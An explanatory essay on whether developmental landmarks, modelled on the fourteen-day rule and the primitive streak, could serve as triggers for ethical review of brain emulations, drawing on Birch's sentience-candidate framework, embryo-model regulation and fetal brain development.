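# Developmental landmarks as triggers for ethical review of brain emulation

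## Brain emulations, review gates and sentience candidates

A brain emulation is a computer model meant to match the components of a particular brain and their interactions at a chosen level of detail. Neuroscientists want such models for basic research into perception, memory and decision-making. Clinicians hope to test treatments on them faster and more cheaply than in living subjects. So far modellers have got furthest with worms and fruit flies, and a human emulation is probably decades away.

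A good enough copy of a brain might have experiences, possibly bad ones, so somebody would have to decide at what point the work needs permission. Embryo research uses a threshold that anyone can check, either fourteen days or the appearance of the primitive streak, the line of cells that marks the start of the body plan. Whether brain emulation could have a similar threshold depends on what an emulation is and how it is created.

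### Emulation and simulation

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) takes its definitions from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A model simulates a brain if it gives the same outputs from the same inputs and starting conditions, by whatever means. It emulates the brain if it does so by running the same internal causes, at a stated level of biophysical detail. The report illustrates the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary, which could reproduce the diarist's style and opinions. If a user asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model would most likely make one up. An emulation of the diarist's brain would either find the stored memory or report that there was none. Max Schons, who led the project, says in the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* that large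 language models are "in a sense" brain simulators but do not share the brain's architecture.

The distinction matters a good deal for ethics. A diary model that prints "I am in pain" has picked up that pattern from people's writing. An emulation would print it through a copy of whatever produces the sentence in the person, and if the same machinery makes the person hurt, there is at least a case for worry. Zanichelli and colleagues set ethics and consciousness aside in the preface to their technical survey. Many neuroscientists use "emulation" and "simulation" interchangeably. "Simulation" is more useful as a broad term for any computer model of neural activity, whether or not it copies a particular brain, which makes emulations a minority of simulations.

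*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the website that accompanies the report, sets a minimum standard for brain emulation. The model must include approximately all of the brain's neurons and follow an accurate connectome, which is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. It must distinguish types of cell, treat each neuron at least as a point neuron (a model neuron with no shape, which sums its inputs and fires when they cross a threshold), and run on the time scale at which neurons fire. The standard does not require synapses that change with experience, chemical signals such as dopamine, or a body. It also does not require the model to be a good copy, since the team treats faithfulness as a separate quantity, to be measured against recordings from the animal. In the report, "whole brain" means 90 percent of the neurons,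 but on the website it means 95 percent of the neurons across 95 percent of the volume, so any rule that relied on the phrase would have changed with the definition.

### Connectome, point neuron and fidelity: a small example

According to Mineault's *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), modellers who simulate a connectome usually write it as a matrix, in which the entry *A*<sub>ij</sub> is the number of synapses from neuron *j* to neuron *i*, positive if the connection excites and negative if it inhibits. In the simplest version, which Philip Shiu and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024, every neuron in the fly brain has identical settings, and a single constant *w*, tuned by trial and error, converts synapse counts into connection strengths. A spike in neuron *j* moves the voltage of neuron *i* by *w* × *A*<sub>ij</sub>. Between spikes, the voltage leaks back towards rest.

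As an example with invented numbers, suppose that neuron C fires when its voltage rises 10 millivolts above rest, and that each active synapse changes that voltage by half a millivolt. Neurons A and B each make 12 excitatory synapses onto C, and neuron D makes 8 inhibitory ones. A spike from A alone raises C's voltage by 6 millivolts, so C does not fire. If A and B fire together, the voltage rises by 12 millivolts and C fires. If D fires at the same time, it reduces the rise to 8 millivolts, and C does not fire.

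Now suppose C has a shape, and B's synapses sit at the far end of a long branch, so that half of B's signal fades before it reaches the part of C where spikes start. A and B together now lift C by only 9 millivolts, and C no longer fires. The two models have the same connectome but behave differently because they differ in fidelity, which is how much of the biology a model keeps, from simple spiking units like the first C up to detailed cell chemistry. A connectome alone leaves most of this biology unspecified. Mineault points out that it lacks the exact strength and delay of each synapse and the electrical properties of each neuron, so modellers guess these, borrow them from the literature or fit them to data.

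Nobody knows how much fidelity a brain emulation needs, even if the only aim is to reproduce behaviour. Zanichelli and colleagues call this a central unresolved question for the field, and they list gap junctions (direct electrical links between cells), glial cells and particular proteins among the things that might matter. It is even harder to determine how much fidelity sentience would require, because no animal's behaviour settles that question.

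### The field in late 2026

Zanichelli and colleagues estimated in 2025 that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. For the worm *C. elegans*, which has 300 neurons, researchers have about ten connectomes and models that combine nervous system, body and surroundings to reproduce basic movement. Recordings of the living worm still capture only about half of its neurons at once. Work on the fruit fly has moved fastest. The FlyWire consortium published the connectome of a female fly's brain in October 2024. By June 2026 a team led from Harvard and Princeton had mapped a fly's brain and nerve cord, the insect counterpart of a spinal cord, in one connected map, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly*. A map of the male fly's brain and nerve cord followed in September, and Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* describes it as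 the largest brain map to date. Work on the larval zebrafish is nearly as advanced. Several laboratories have imaged its whole brain finely enough to show synapses, though researchers were still building the connectome in September 2026, according to the Portuguese-language article *O cérebro de uma mosca foi mapeado por completo*.

The largest dense reconstruction from a mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex. Current projects aim for ten cubic millimetres, which is 2 or 3 percent of the brain. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that a full mouse connectome would cost billions of dollars and take up to 17 years. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons thinks five years and $100 million could be enough, but he is projecting from new methods that nobody has yet tried on a whole mouse brain. For the human brain, there is a reconstruction of one cubic millimetre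 of temporal cortex, in which proofreaders had fully checked 104 neurons when Zanichelli and colleagues wrote. Engineers have also simulated networks approaching the human brain in size, but with simplified neurons and no human wiring diagram, mainly to test whether the hardware could handle them.

### Landmarks, gates and sentience

A landmark is an observable event or property in a project that could trigger a review. A review gate is a point that a project may not pass until somebody has reviewed its ethics and given permission. The fourteen-day rule also relies on a landmark, but it is stricter than a gate because it ends the work altogether. Landmarks can fail in two ways. In a false trigger, the landmark appears in a system that no serious theory considers sentient, and the review wastes time. In a missed trigger, a system could well be sentient, but the landmark has not appeared.

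To tell good triggers from false ones, reviewers need some view of which systems could be sentient. The philosopher Jonathan Birch has developed such a view for neural organoids, which are clusters of neural tissue grown from stem cells. In *When is a brain organoid a sentience candidate?*, Birch (2024) defines sentience as the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure or pain. He warns against a weaker definition, under which a system is sentient if it merely responds to sensory stimuli through adaptive internal processes. Some dishes of brain tissue already meet that definition, as would a fair number of simulations.

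Since no one can show that an organoid is sentient, Birch works with the idea of a sentience candidate. A system is a candidate if the evidence meets two conditions:

- it implies a realistic possibility of sentience, one "that it would be irresponsible to ignore" in policy decisions that affect the system;
- it is rich enough for people to identify risks to the system's welfare, and to design and assess precautions.

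Birch admits that the word "irresponsible" brings in a value judgement. The second condition excludes systems about which one can only speculate. An emulation might meet it rather well. If the copy is faithful, biologists' knowledge of the animal's welfare can help predict what could go wrong for the copy. An experimenter can also read every variable in the model, which no one can do with a living brain.

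To apply the first condition, Birch needs a way to decide which possibilities are realistic, even though scientists agree on no theory of consciousness. He argues that they could at least agree on the range of positions to take seriously. He sets out five, each attributing sentience more widely than the one before.

- R1. Sentience requires neural mechanisms that only primates have, for example in the granular prefrontal cortex, a part of the frontal lobe. Edmund Rolls, who ties consciousness to a complex kind of thought about one's own thoughts, belongs here.
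- R2. Sentience requires mechanisms peculiar to the neocortex, the layered outer sheet of the mammalian brain, so only mammals have it. Some theorists in this group stress the large pyramidal neurons in the neocortex's fifth layer.
- R3. Mammals need a neocortex for sentience, but other animals can do the same work with other structures, such as the pallium of birds. Birch places most versions of global workspace theory here, on which a mental content becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many of its systems at once.
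- R4. Even mammals can have a minimal form of sentience without a neocortex, through mechanisms beneath it that integrate information and crucially involve the midbrain. Animals without backbones have no sentience.
- R5. Midbrain mechanisms are enough in vertebrates, and other brains can achieve sentience through mechanisms with analogous functions, such as the central complex of insects. Andrew Barron and Colin Klein defend a version of this view. Bjorn Merker, Jaak Panksepp and Mark Solms, the best-known midbrain theorists, are neutral between R4 and R5.

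Birch places outside the range both the view that sentience needs natural language and, at the other extreme, the view that a spinal cord could be sentient by itself. He does not claim to have refuted either, only that neither has enough evidence to guide decisions. An entity is a candidate if it would be sentient on at least one position within the range. A mouse would be sentient on every position except R1. A fly would be sentient only on R5, but R5 is within the range, so insects are candidates, and Birch includes bees.

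Birch holds that when a system is a sentience candidate, it is reckless or negligent to make decisions that risk its suffering without asking what precautions would be proportionate. One option he considers is a moratorium. Another, closer to how animal research works, is in effect a review gate, where every study on a candidate undergoes ethical review that weighs harms and benefits.

Birch wrote all this about nervous systems made of living cells. Applying his five positions to software requires the further premise that sentience depends on a brain's causal organisation and not on its material. For anyone who thinks only living tissue can feel, every landmark in an emulation is a false trigger. Those who accept the premise can ask roughly the same questions about an emulated mouse that Birch asks about a mouse, with the extra worry that the model may have left out whatever produces sentience.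 The disagreement over the premise is no closer to being settled than the one among R1 to R5, and both sides seem to deserve serious consideration. A review board would have reason to treat the premise as a realistic possibility, as Birch treats his five positions.

### In what sense an emulation develops

An embryo goes through its stages in a fixed order, so if the primitive streak has not appeared, no later stage has happened either. This makes a single visible event useful as a marker. Neural organoids also grow over months, so an observer can watch for changes.

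The emulation of a scanned adult brain has no developmental history. Technicians chemically fix a dead brain, slice it into sections tens of nanometres thick and image each one. Software and human proofreaders then trace the neurons through the images. The result is a map of an adult brain's wiring, and all of it runs as soon as a modeller starts the program. Leong (2026), in *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain*, describes how hobbyists had the male fly connectome's 166,000 or so neurons playing *Doom* and *Super Mario 64* within days of its release. Mineault dismisses such demonstrations, writing that nobody has uploaded a fly, that virtual fly brains are not conscious, and that most of the projects whose code he could find do not run a full loop from sensation to movement. None of these models went through anything like the second or third week of development.

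If the trigger were a pattern of activity, such as a rhythm, the model might show it in the first simulated second, and the review would start after the event it was supposed to precede. A team could limit the damage by running the model in short bursts and checking the record between them, but it would have to plan for that in advance. Otherwise, the gate has to depend on facts that the team knows before it starts the model.

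Some emulations are partial exceptions. Researchers have mapped worms at five stages of development, and the zebrafish they scan are larvae about a week old or younger, so a project could emulate a young brain or a series of brains at different ages. A model could also grow and prune its own connections, which Zanichelli and colleagues place at the top of their scale for plasticity (lasting changes in synapses caused by activity). Ordinarily, though, an emulation copies an adult brain, and any development happens in the project around the model. This development can take four forms.

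The model can gain neurons. A team may start with a small circuit, then model one brain area, then several, and finally the whole brain. This kind of change looks most like growth, and the team knows the number of neurons before every run.

A modeller can raise an emulation's fidelity without adding neurons by replacing random wiring with a real connectome, point neurons with branching ones, and one generic cell type with dozens. A project can also lower fidelity, for instance to save computing time, whereas an embryo never returns to an earlier stage of development.

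A modeller can add plasticity, chemical signals such as dopamine, a virtual body or learning to a running brain model, or remove them again, one at a time and in any order. One of the *Doom* players, Alex Wormuth, made the simulation stimulate two of the fly's dopamine-releasing cells whenever the player's character took damage. Modellers know which functions they have added, but they have to run the model to see what it does with them.

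Finally, the field can move to more complex species, roughly from worm to fly and fish, then to mouse and human. This order reflects cost and difficulty rather than a law of development. In March 2026, Eon Systems, a startup that claims to have put an emulated fly brain into a virtual body, planned to emulate a mouse within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. The company would then move directly from an animal that is sentient only on R5 to one that is sentient on four of the five positions.

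These four kinds of progress can happen at different rates. The simulations that approach human scale are crude, while the best worm models have a body and an environment but only 300 neurons. When Zanichelli and colleagues scored existing brain models from 0 to 3 on ten dimensions, no model did well on all of them. Because a project can be far along in one respect and barely started in another, no single date in its development corresponds to day fourteen.

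## The primitive streak and the fourteen-day rule

The British committee that made the fourteen-day limit famous was chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock. Its *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (Warnock, 1984), usually called the Warnock Report, describes the stages of early embryonic development for lay readers. A fertilised egg divides into two cells, then four, then eight. It reaches the uterus four or five days after fertilisation as a loose cluster of sixteen or more cells, which becomes a hollow ball as fluid collects inside. A thicker patch on the wall of the ball develops into the embryo proper. On about the sixth day the ball begins to embed itself in the lining of the uterus, and it finishes between the eleventh and thirteenth days. Meanwhile a flat plate of cells, the embryonic disc, forms inside the ball.

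The primitive streak appears on the disc on the fourteenth or fifteenth day, as a heap of cells at one end. Cells then move inwards through the streak and form three layers, from which all the body's later tissues grow. Up to this point, one disc can still become two embryos. If two streaks form, the result is identical twins, and Warnock's committee gave this as the latest stage at which they can arise. A groove that will become the nervous system appears on about the seventeenth day. By the twenty-second or twenty-third day, still months before any plausible experience, its edges have risen into folds and started to fuse into a tube, the forerunner of the spinal cord.

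### The reasons for the limit

The limit first appeared in the United States. In 1979, the year after the first birth from in vitro fertilisation (IVF, in which doctors fertilise eggs in a dish), the Ethics Advisory Board of the US health department suggested allowing research on human embryos up to the fourteenth day. The suggestion never became US law, according to the Baker Institute's *The Warnock Report and International Human Embryo Research Policies*, although scientists use the limit as a guide.

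The British government set up Warnock's committee in 1982. Its members asked how it is right to treat an embryo and declined to say when a person begins, which they thought was partly a moral question. Three of them opposed all embryo research. The majority accepted it under licence and then had to decide how long an embryo could be kept alive.

The committee found no obvious point in embryonic development at which to set a limit on research. Each stage depends on the one before, and the members wrote that no part of the process was more important than another. They still wanted a precise limit, to calm public anxiety. The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists proposed seventeen days, when neural development starts. The British Medical Association proposed fourteen, and the Medical Research Council preferred the end of implantation. Others argued that research could not harm an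 embryo as long as it could not feel pain, so the limit could be set when the neural tube began to close, or even a few days, for safety, before the nervous system began to function. The committee pointed out that nobody knew when the nervous system began to function, so that event could not be used to fix a limit.

The sixteen members of the Warnock committee chose the streak at a meeting on 9 November 1983, according to Franklin (2019), in *Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report*. They chose it because, they said, it marks the beginning of the embryo's individual development. Before the streak forms, an embryo might still become two people, so it is hard to say that one particular individual already exists. Most authorities dated the streak to about day fifteen, so the committee set the limit for embryo research at fourteen days after fertilisation and recommended making it a crime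 to exceed that limit.

In *Should we extend the 14-day period for cultivating human embryos?*, from the Progress Educational Trust (PET), a British fertility and genetics charity, one commentator finds the twinning argument an odd basis for such an influential rule, since an embryo in a research dish will never become an individual.

In 1994 a panel at the US National Institutes of Health reached the same limit by considering sentience. *Addressing the ethical issues raised by synthetic human entities with embryo-like features* (Aach et al., 2017) quotes the panel's reasoning that there is "no neural tissue whatsoever prior to the primitive streak", and so no possibility of sentience. The panel discussed twinning and the embryo's potential to become a person, but does not seem to have found either decisive. At least one panellist thought the start of the heartbeat, at day 22, was also significant.

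Later writers often conflate these two justifications. Aach and colleagues write that Warnock's committee chose the start of neural development as its reference point and subtracted a few days to exclude pain. In the 1984 text, the committee attributes that suggestion to people who thought only pain mattered, and reports it as one view among several. The PET commentator finds that many people mistakenly believe the streak is the beginning of the nervous system.

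The difference matters when someone proposes moving the limit. Twinning ends when the streak forms, however good the case for further research, so someone who cares about individuality has no reason to accept a later date. Someone who cares only about pain could accept a limit weeks later, and probably months later. A person who thinks an embryo has full moral status from conception will reject both the current limit and a later one. Aach and colleagues call the rule an uneasy compromise between these positions, and they point out that the commissions never thought the streak had moral significance in itself. It came before the features they did consider significant, and it gave researchers a clear point at which to stop.

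### A date and a streak

Warnock insisted on a limit set in days. According to PET's *The Warnock Report and the 14-day rule*, she knew that a law needs certainty and that inspectors could apply a count of days more consistently than a stage of development. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* quotes her remark that "everyone can count up to 14" and that everyone can keep and examine records.

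Parliament adopted the limit in the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, which bans keeping an embryo after the streak has appeared. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body, has noted that "primitive streak" is a potentially ambiguous term. The Act deals with this by treating the streak as having appeared no later than the end of fourteen days from the day on which the process of creating the embryo began. If the streak appears earlier, research must stop then. Otherwise, an inspector can check compliance from the laboratory's records without examining the embryo. The streak is the reason for the limit's timing, but in practice the date usually determines when research must stop.

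### Streaks without embryos

For a quarter of a century the rule barely constrained embryologists, because nobody could keep a human embryo alive in a dish for that long. In 2016 two groups cultured embryos to day thirteen. According to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Key Messages*, laboratories now destroy embryos at fourteen days because of the law rather than technical limits.

By then, stem-cell research had produced a stranger difficulty. In 2014 Aryeh Warmflash and colleagues grew human pluripotent stem cells, which can turn into any tissue of the body, in colonies of controlled size and shape. When they added BMP4, a signalling protein, the colonies formed a primitive streak and ordered layers of the three basic cell types. Colonies without the imposed shape formed neither. Because the colonies were round, the streak was a ring rather than a line, as it is in an embryo.

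Nobody thought these colonies were embryos, and the fourteen-day rule did not apply to them. The ring was a false trigger because it did not indicate approaching sentience. But commentators expected better models to follow and saw a dilemma. Scientists want a model that closely resembles an embryo, but the closer the resemblance, the stronger the case for stopping it at the streak. They also cannot tell how well a model's streak matches a real one without studying embryos at the stage the rule forbids.

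Aach and colleagues thought the problem went deeper. The rule assumes that an embryo must pass through the streak to reach a nervous system, but an engineered entity might not have to. A laboratory could turn stem cells into the three basic cell types, print them in layers with suitable chemical signals, and obtain something that went on to form neural tissue without forming a streak. The rule would then never apply. Aach and colleagues compare it to a stop sign on a road that drivers can now leave. Moving the limit to day ten or day twenty-eight would not fix this missed trigger, since engineers might find a way around any stage.

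In 2017 this was mostly a forecast, although the group had already met the problem. In 2011 they had injected human stem cells into mouse embryos stripped of their own cells, hoping that signals left in the scaffold would turn the human cells into many tissues at once. They soon realised that the experiment might produce a rudimentary heart supplying a rudimentary brain without first forming a streak. They consulted their institution's stem-cell oversight committee, which found that the experiments broke no existing guideline and asked to hear about further developments. The group later gave up, largely because they could not get enough nutrients through the scaffold. The review took place only because the researchers asked for one, and the reviewers had no landmark to apply.

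### Limits that rest on what matters

Aach and colleagues proposed tying limits as directly as possible to the features that cause moral concern. If the concern is pain, the limit should fall where the neural machinery for pain appears, however the entity developed. They compared such limits to a fence around a territory, which blocks entry from every direction.

Their plan begins by listing the features that people have treated as morally important in embryos, such as the capacity for pain, the start of brain activity, the heartbeat and a recognisably human form. Researchers would then ask whether each feature also matters in an engineered entity, including in combinations that nature never produces, such as a beating human heart joined to a brain that cannot feel. Finally, biologists would identify what produces each feature, so that a limit could name tissues and functions that a laboratory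 can look for.

The last step also allows for a safety margin. Suppose that pain depends on several kinds of neuron, all of them necessary, along the pathway from the body's damage sensors to the cortex. A rule could require that at least two kinds be missing or inactive. If one of them then developed by accident, pain would remain impossible because the other would still be missing or inactive. Aach and colleagues offer this only as an illustration, and they note that a list of necessary parts might be wrong, since people with central pain syndrome feel pain without the complete normal pathway.

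They do not recommend replacing the rule for ordinary embryos, because those embryos normally form a primitive streak and the old limit still covers them. For engineered entities, they want scientists, philosophers, and religious and other traditions to explore the questions before any commission tries to write rules.

The weak point of the proposal is how much it requires people to know. Warnock's committee could leave open which features matter most, provided that the streak came before all of them. The proposal has to specify which features matter, and people disagree about that. Starr (2026) presented the framework of Naomi Moris and colleagues to a general readership in *What are the morally relevant features of stem-cell-based embryo models?* In *Morally relevant features warranting ethical oversight in human stem cell-based embryo models*, Moris and colleagues concede that it is hard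 to identify what gives an embryo its moral value, and that scientists do not know exactly when or how the perception of pain emerges.

They propose replacing the single limit with five features that reviewers weigh together: the developmental stage, the integration of organ systems, the potential to become a fetus, the capacity to form neural circuits, and anything that worries the public. None of the five is meant as a cut-off, and they do not add up to one scale. This suits a committee judging a particular experiment, but it is much less useful to an inspector checking whether a laboratory has broken a rule, or to a laboratory that wants to know in advance whether it would break one.

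Others want to keep a fixed limit. *A two-tier framework for responsible research on human embryo models* (2026), published in *Cell*, proposes two levels of oversight based on one such limit, partly to avoid restrictions that might hold the field back for decades. A fixed limit restores some of the certainty that Warnock valued. But if the limit refers to a stage that a model can skip, it is open to the same objection as the primitive streak.

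There is also disagreement about whether embryo models deserve the concern at all. *Human stem cell-based embryo models*, a 2026 article in *Human Reproduction*, notes that, unlike embryos, the models do not come from the fusion of egg and sperm, have no intended parents, and are not made to start a pregnancy. Those differences remove many worries about parenthood, but they have no bearing on whether a model could feel anything. *When embryo-likeness has moral consequences* (BMJ, 2026) argues that a model with the same morally relevant features as an embryo has the same moral status, even if regulators have reasons to govern the two differently. A model that lacks those features does ease the ethical concern. The same reasoning applies to brain emulation, which aims to produce a close copy, so the more the project succeeds, the less its makers can say that the emulation is only a model.

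### Where the rules stood in 2025 and 2026

The International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) writes guidelines that laboratories around the world follow. In 2016 it recommended review for embryo-like structures that might have the potential to form a human organism, and a ban on any that broke the fourteen-day rule. Williams reported in *Human Stem Cell Research Guidelines Updated* that the ISSCR removed the fourteen-day limit for embryos in May 2021. The new guidelines did not change any country's law.

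The 2021 guidelines also divided embryo models into two classes. "Integrated" models contained both embryonic tissue and the supporting tissues that become the placenta and membranes, while "non-integrated" models lacked the supporting tissues. The guidelines required stricter oversight of integrated models because they seemed to have more potential to develop as an embryo does. The division was clear and easy to apply, but according to PET's *Complexity without ethics*, the drafters of a British code of practice objected that some models classed as non-integrated had later developed complex features, which their initial category did not predict.

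The revisions that ISSCR (2025) announced apply only to embryo models. PET's *ISSCR requires expanded oversight of embryo models, bans ectogenesis* explains that they require oversight of more of this work and prohibit using the models for ectogenesis, the growth of a fetus outside the body.

In 2024 the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which regulates embryo research in Britain, recommended that Parliament extend the limit to 28 days, according to PET's *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*. Supporters hope to learn about miscarriage, congenital disorders and stages of development that nobody can currently observe. One proposal, excerpted in Briefly's *Human embryo research*, would tie the new limit to the closure of the neural tube. The tube is visible, and it closes before the embryo has working neurons or sensation. The proposal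 keeps the 1990 design but replaces the primitive streak with a later stage.

In 2016 the Stanford law professor Henry Greely saw no acceptable place for a limit later than fourteen days. The Center for Genetics and Society's *The Push to Change the 14-Day Rule* quotes him asking whether the next stop would be the twelve weeks of many European abortion laws, or viability at about 23 weeks. Neural tube closure partly meets his objection, because it is a definite event and there is a reason to choose it. But that reason matters only to people concerned with sentience, and a limit set there could no longer rest on the simpler claim that the embryo has no neural tissue at all.

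No government had acted on the recommendation by the end of 2026. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics began a review, and in *Science, ethics and the 14-day rule for human embryo research* it promised a final report for mid-2026. In December 2026 its *Public dialogue* still presented the change as an open question, with the fourteen-day limit in place. On 10 November 2026 the Dutch parliament passed a law that lets scientists create embryos purely for research, where previously they could use only embryos left over from fertility treatment. The senate approved it by 38 votes to 35, according to Infobae's *Países Bajos aprobó una ley que permite crear embriones humanos* (2026). The law keeps the fourteen-day maximum.

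### Four tests for a landmark

The streak's record with embryos and with embryo models suggests what to ask of any landmark for brain emulation. A good one should be:

- **observable**: an outsider can tell whether it has appeared, without relying on the project's own judgement;
- **early**: it appears no later than the thing of concern;
- **specific**: it produces few false triggers;
- **unavoidable**: a project cannot reach the stage of concern without passing it.

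Anyone with a microscope and some training can see the streak in an embryo, and people with neither can check the limit by counting days. The count needs an agreed starting point, which fertilisation provides for embryos. Stem cells start in a different state from a fertilised egg, so fourteen days in a dish need not correspond to fourteen days of an embryo's life. The ring-shaped streak of 2014 also shows that reviewers may have to decide what counts as the landmark.

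In an embryo, the primitive streak appears two or three days before the neural groove and about a week before the neural tube closes. Aach and colleagues cite an estimate that the neural basis of pain develops at about 20 weeks of gestation, roughly 16 weeks after the streak. Because of that margin, reviewers do not need to know exactly when experience begins. The margin is not guaranteed in an engineered model, which might form neural tissue before a streak or never form a streak.

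The primitive streak is not a specific landmark if the concern is sentience. An embryo that has just formed a streak has no nervous system, so every such embryo is a false trigger. Warnock's committee hardly faced this problem because its concern was individuality, which arrives with the streak. Earlier landmarks tend to be less specific, because a landmark that gives months of warning will appear in many systems that feel nothing yet. How much this matters depends on what the landmark triggers. False triggers do the most damage when they end the experiment, and the case for extending the limit to 28 days rests largely on the research lost in this way. Far more false triggers are acceptable if the landmark only prompts a review.

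Warnock's committee noted that an embryo stops developing if any stage fails to occur normally, at the right time and in the right sequence. The primitive streak can therefore serve as a checkpoint despite having no intrinsic moral importance, because every embryo must form it to develop further. Embryo models may be able to develop without forming a streak, which makes it an unreliable checkpoint for them. Emulations have no fixed order of development, so they may also be able to skip a landmark chosen as a checkpoint.

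## The human fetus and newborn: what appears before experience

A human embryo starts with no nervous system and normally grows into a person who can report what they feel. Experience must begin somewhere in between, so researchers can study landmarks in brain development in a being known to become sentient. They cannot yet do this with an organoid or an emulation. Scientists still disagree about when experience begins, with proposed dates ranging from 12 weeks of pregnancy to the first birthday or later.

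Doctors count pregnancy in weeks of gestation, starting from the mother's last period, about two weeks before fertilisation. The primitive streak appears at about 4 weeks on this count, and full-term birth comes at about 40.

### A timetable of the developing brain

The thalamus, deep in the brain, relays signals from the eyes, ears and skin to the cortex. As its fibres grow toward the developing cortex, they pause in the subplate, a temporary layer beneath it. An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp.

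| Landmark | Approximate age (weeks of gestation unless stated) | How researchers observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Production of neurons for the cortex | 8 to 24, with some later | microscopy of fetal tissue |
| First synapses around the future cortex | 8 to 10 | electron microscopy |
| First reported electrical activity in the brain | 12 | EEG |
| Thalamic fibres gather in the subplate | 17 to 25, with first arrivals perhaps at 12 | microscopy of fetal tissue |
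| Thalamic fibres connect with the cortex | from 24 | microscopy of fetal tissue |
| Brain responses to sound | from 27 | magnetic recordings through the mother's abdomen |
| Distinct active and quiet sleep | emerging at 28 to 32 | EEG, eye movements and heart rate |
| Response to one odd tone among identical ones | 28 to 32 | recordings from preterm babies |
| Change from intermittent to continuous EEG | about 30 when awake or in active sleep, around term or later in quiet sleep | EEG of preterm babies |
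| Response to a broken pattern of tone sequences | 35, on weak evidence | magnetic recordings through the mother's abdomen |
| Late cortical response to a broken pattern | 3 months after birth | EEG |
| Late cortical response that jumps when a face becomes visible | 5 months after birth | EEG |

The ages for neurons, synapses, sleep states and continuous EEG are rounded textbook values, and they vary by a week or more depending on the baby and the method. The age for the earliest electrical activity comes from work by Okamoto and Kirikae, according to *Monitoring Fetal Electroencephalogram Intrapartum*.

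The arrival of the thalamic fibres is the most disputed landmark. Moser, Schleger and colleagues (2021), in *Magnetoencephalographic signatures of conscious processing before birth*, say the fibres gather in the subplate between 15 and 23 weeks after conception and the pathway is complete after 24 weeks of gestation. *Towards a neuroethological approach to consciousness* dates the connections to week 25. Stuart Derbyshire and John Bockmann, who study fetal pain, think working fibres reach the subplate at about 12 weeks. The thalamus can therefore be said to reach the cortex at 12, 17 or 24 weeks, depending on what counts as reaching it. The ring-shaped primitive streaks of 2014 raised the same problem of definition.

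The EEG of a very premature baby alternates between bursts of high voltage and nearly flat stretches, a pattern that *Neuroprocessing Mechanisms of Music during Fetal and Neonatal Development* describes as intermittent. The flat stretches shorten over the weeks and disappear first from wakefulness and active sleep. Traces can remain in quiet sleep until a few weeks after a full-term birth. An observer therefore has to know whether a baby is awake, in active sleep or in quiet sleep to judge whether its EEG is continuous. Researchers use this changing pattern to compare organoids with preterm babies.

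Newborns spend about half their sleep in active sleep, which involves rapid eye movements, and the rest in quiet sleep (Moser, Schleger and colleagues, 2020, *Magnetoencephalographic signatures of hierarchical rule learning in newborns*). Heart rate varies more in active sleep and wakefulness than in quiet sleep, so researchers can estimate a fetus's state from its heartbeat alone, although they cannot tell active sleep from wakefulness this way. Brainstem circuits control these states, and Birch's rule for organoids relies on that link.

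### Rival dates for the onset of experience

The earliest dates for sentience come from theorists who think midbrain mechanisms are enough for it, the positions Birch calls R4 and R5. They stress two structures: the superior colliculus, which helps an animal turn towards things around it, and the periaqueductal gray, which helps control defensive reactions. *The Edge of Sentience* (Birch 2024) collects evidence on when these start to work. By about 18 weeks a fetus pulls away from a needle and its heart slows, which suggests the periaqueductal gray is working. The layers of the superior colliculus are visible from about 16 weeks and almost complete by 20. Some researchers think the relevant regions could function at 15 weeks, or even at 12.

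Derbyshire once held nearly the opposite view. In the 1990s he called "fetal pain" a misnomer and argued that conscious experience starts about four months after birth, through contact with other people. In 2007 he told a committee of the British parliament that the fetus is not conscious, and the committee quoted him at length and found no evidence that fetuses consciously feel pain. In 2010 he joined a working group of the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists (RCOG), which concluded that a fetus cannot feel pain before 24 weeks.

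By 2020 Derbyshire and Bockmann were arguing for a simple, unreflective kind of pain from as early as 12 weeks. They cited studies suggesting that the areas of cortex usually linked to pain are neither necessary nor sufficient for it. They also cited evidence that the subplate performs some of the cortex's functions before the cortex matures, but that evidence came from a study of hearing in ferrets and bears only indirectly on pain in humans. Their case for 12 weeks depends more on the midbrain.

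Birch considers a human fetus a sentience candidate from 12 weeks, the start of the second trimester, because he uses the earliest estimate that a credible, evidence-based theory supports. He separates this date from abortion law, which he thinks should depend on personhood and a woman's control of her own body.

Accounts that trace consciousness to the midbrain still differ on when it begins. *When does consciousness arise?* also traces consciousness to structures below the cortex, but gives the third trimester as the most likely starting point, with rudiments perhaps emerging towards the end of the second. That is about three months later than Birch's date.

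Theorists who think consciousness requires a working link between thalamus and cortex place its earliest onset at about 24 weeks. *Evidences of emerging pain consciousness during prenatal development*, a review whose search found only eight relevant papers, concludes on anatomical grounds that consciousness is unlikely before then. In 2022 a new RCOG working group moved the date later, calling pain before 28 weeks unlikely. Derbyshire belonged to the group, but its report did not cite his 2020 article.

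If experience needs signals from the thalamus to reach the cortex, it cannot start before fibres connect the two, though it could start well afterwards. The 2010 RCOG group reasoned that pain before 24 weeks was impossible because most pain scientists thought the cortex was necessary for pain. Birch calls this a fallacy, because the minority view could still be correct.

Others date the onset of experience to birth. The neonatologist Hugo Lagercrantz points to a surge of noradrenaline at birth from the locus coeruleus, a small brainstem nucleus that controls arousal. The baby becomes alert and cries within seconds. The neuroscientist Christof Koch, in *What Do Babies Really Know?*, suggests that a fetus may feel only as much as an adult does in dreamless sleep, and that birth may trigger its first experience. *Tail Docking of Canine Puppies* describes a possible mechanism in animals. In species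 born with mature nervous systems, it says, inhibitory chemicals keep the fetus unconscious until birth lifts the inhibition.

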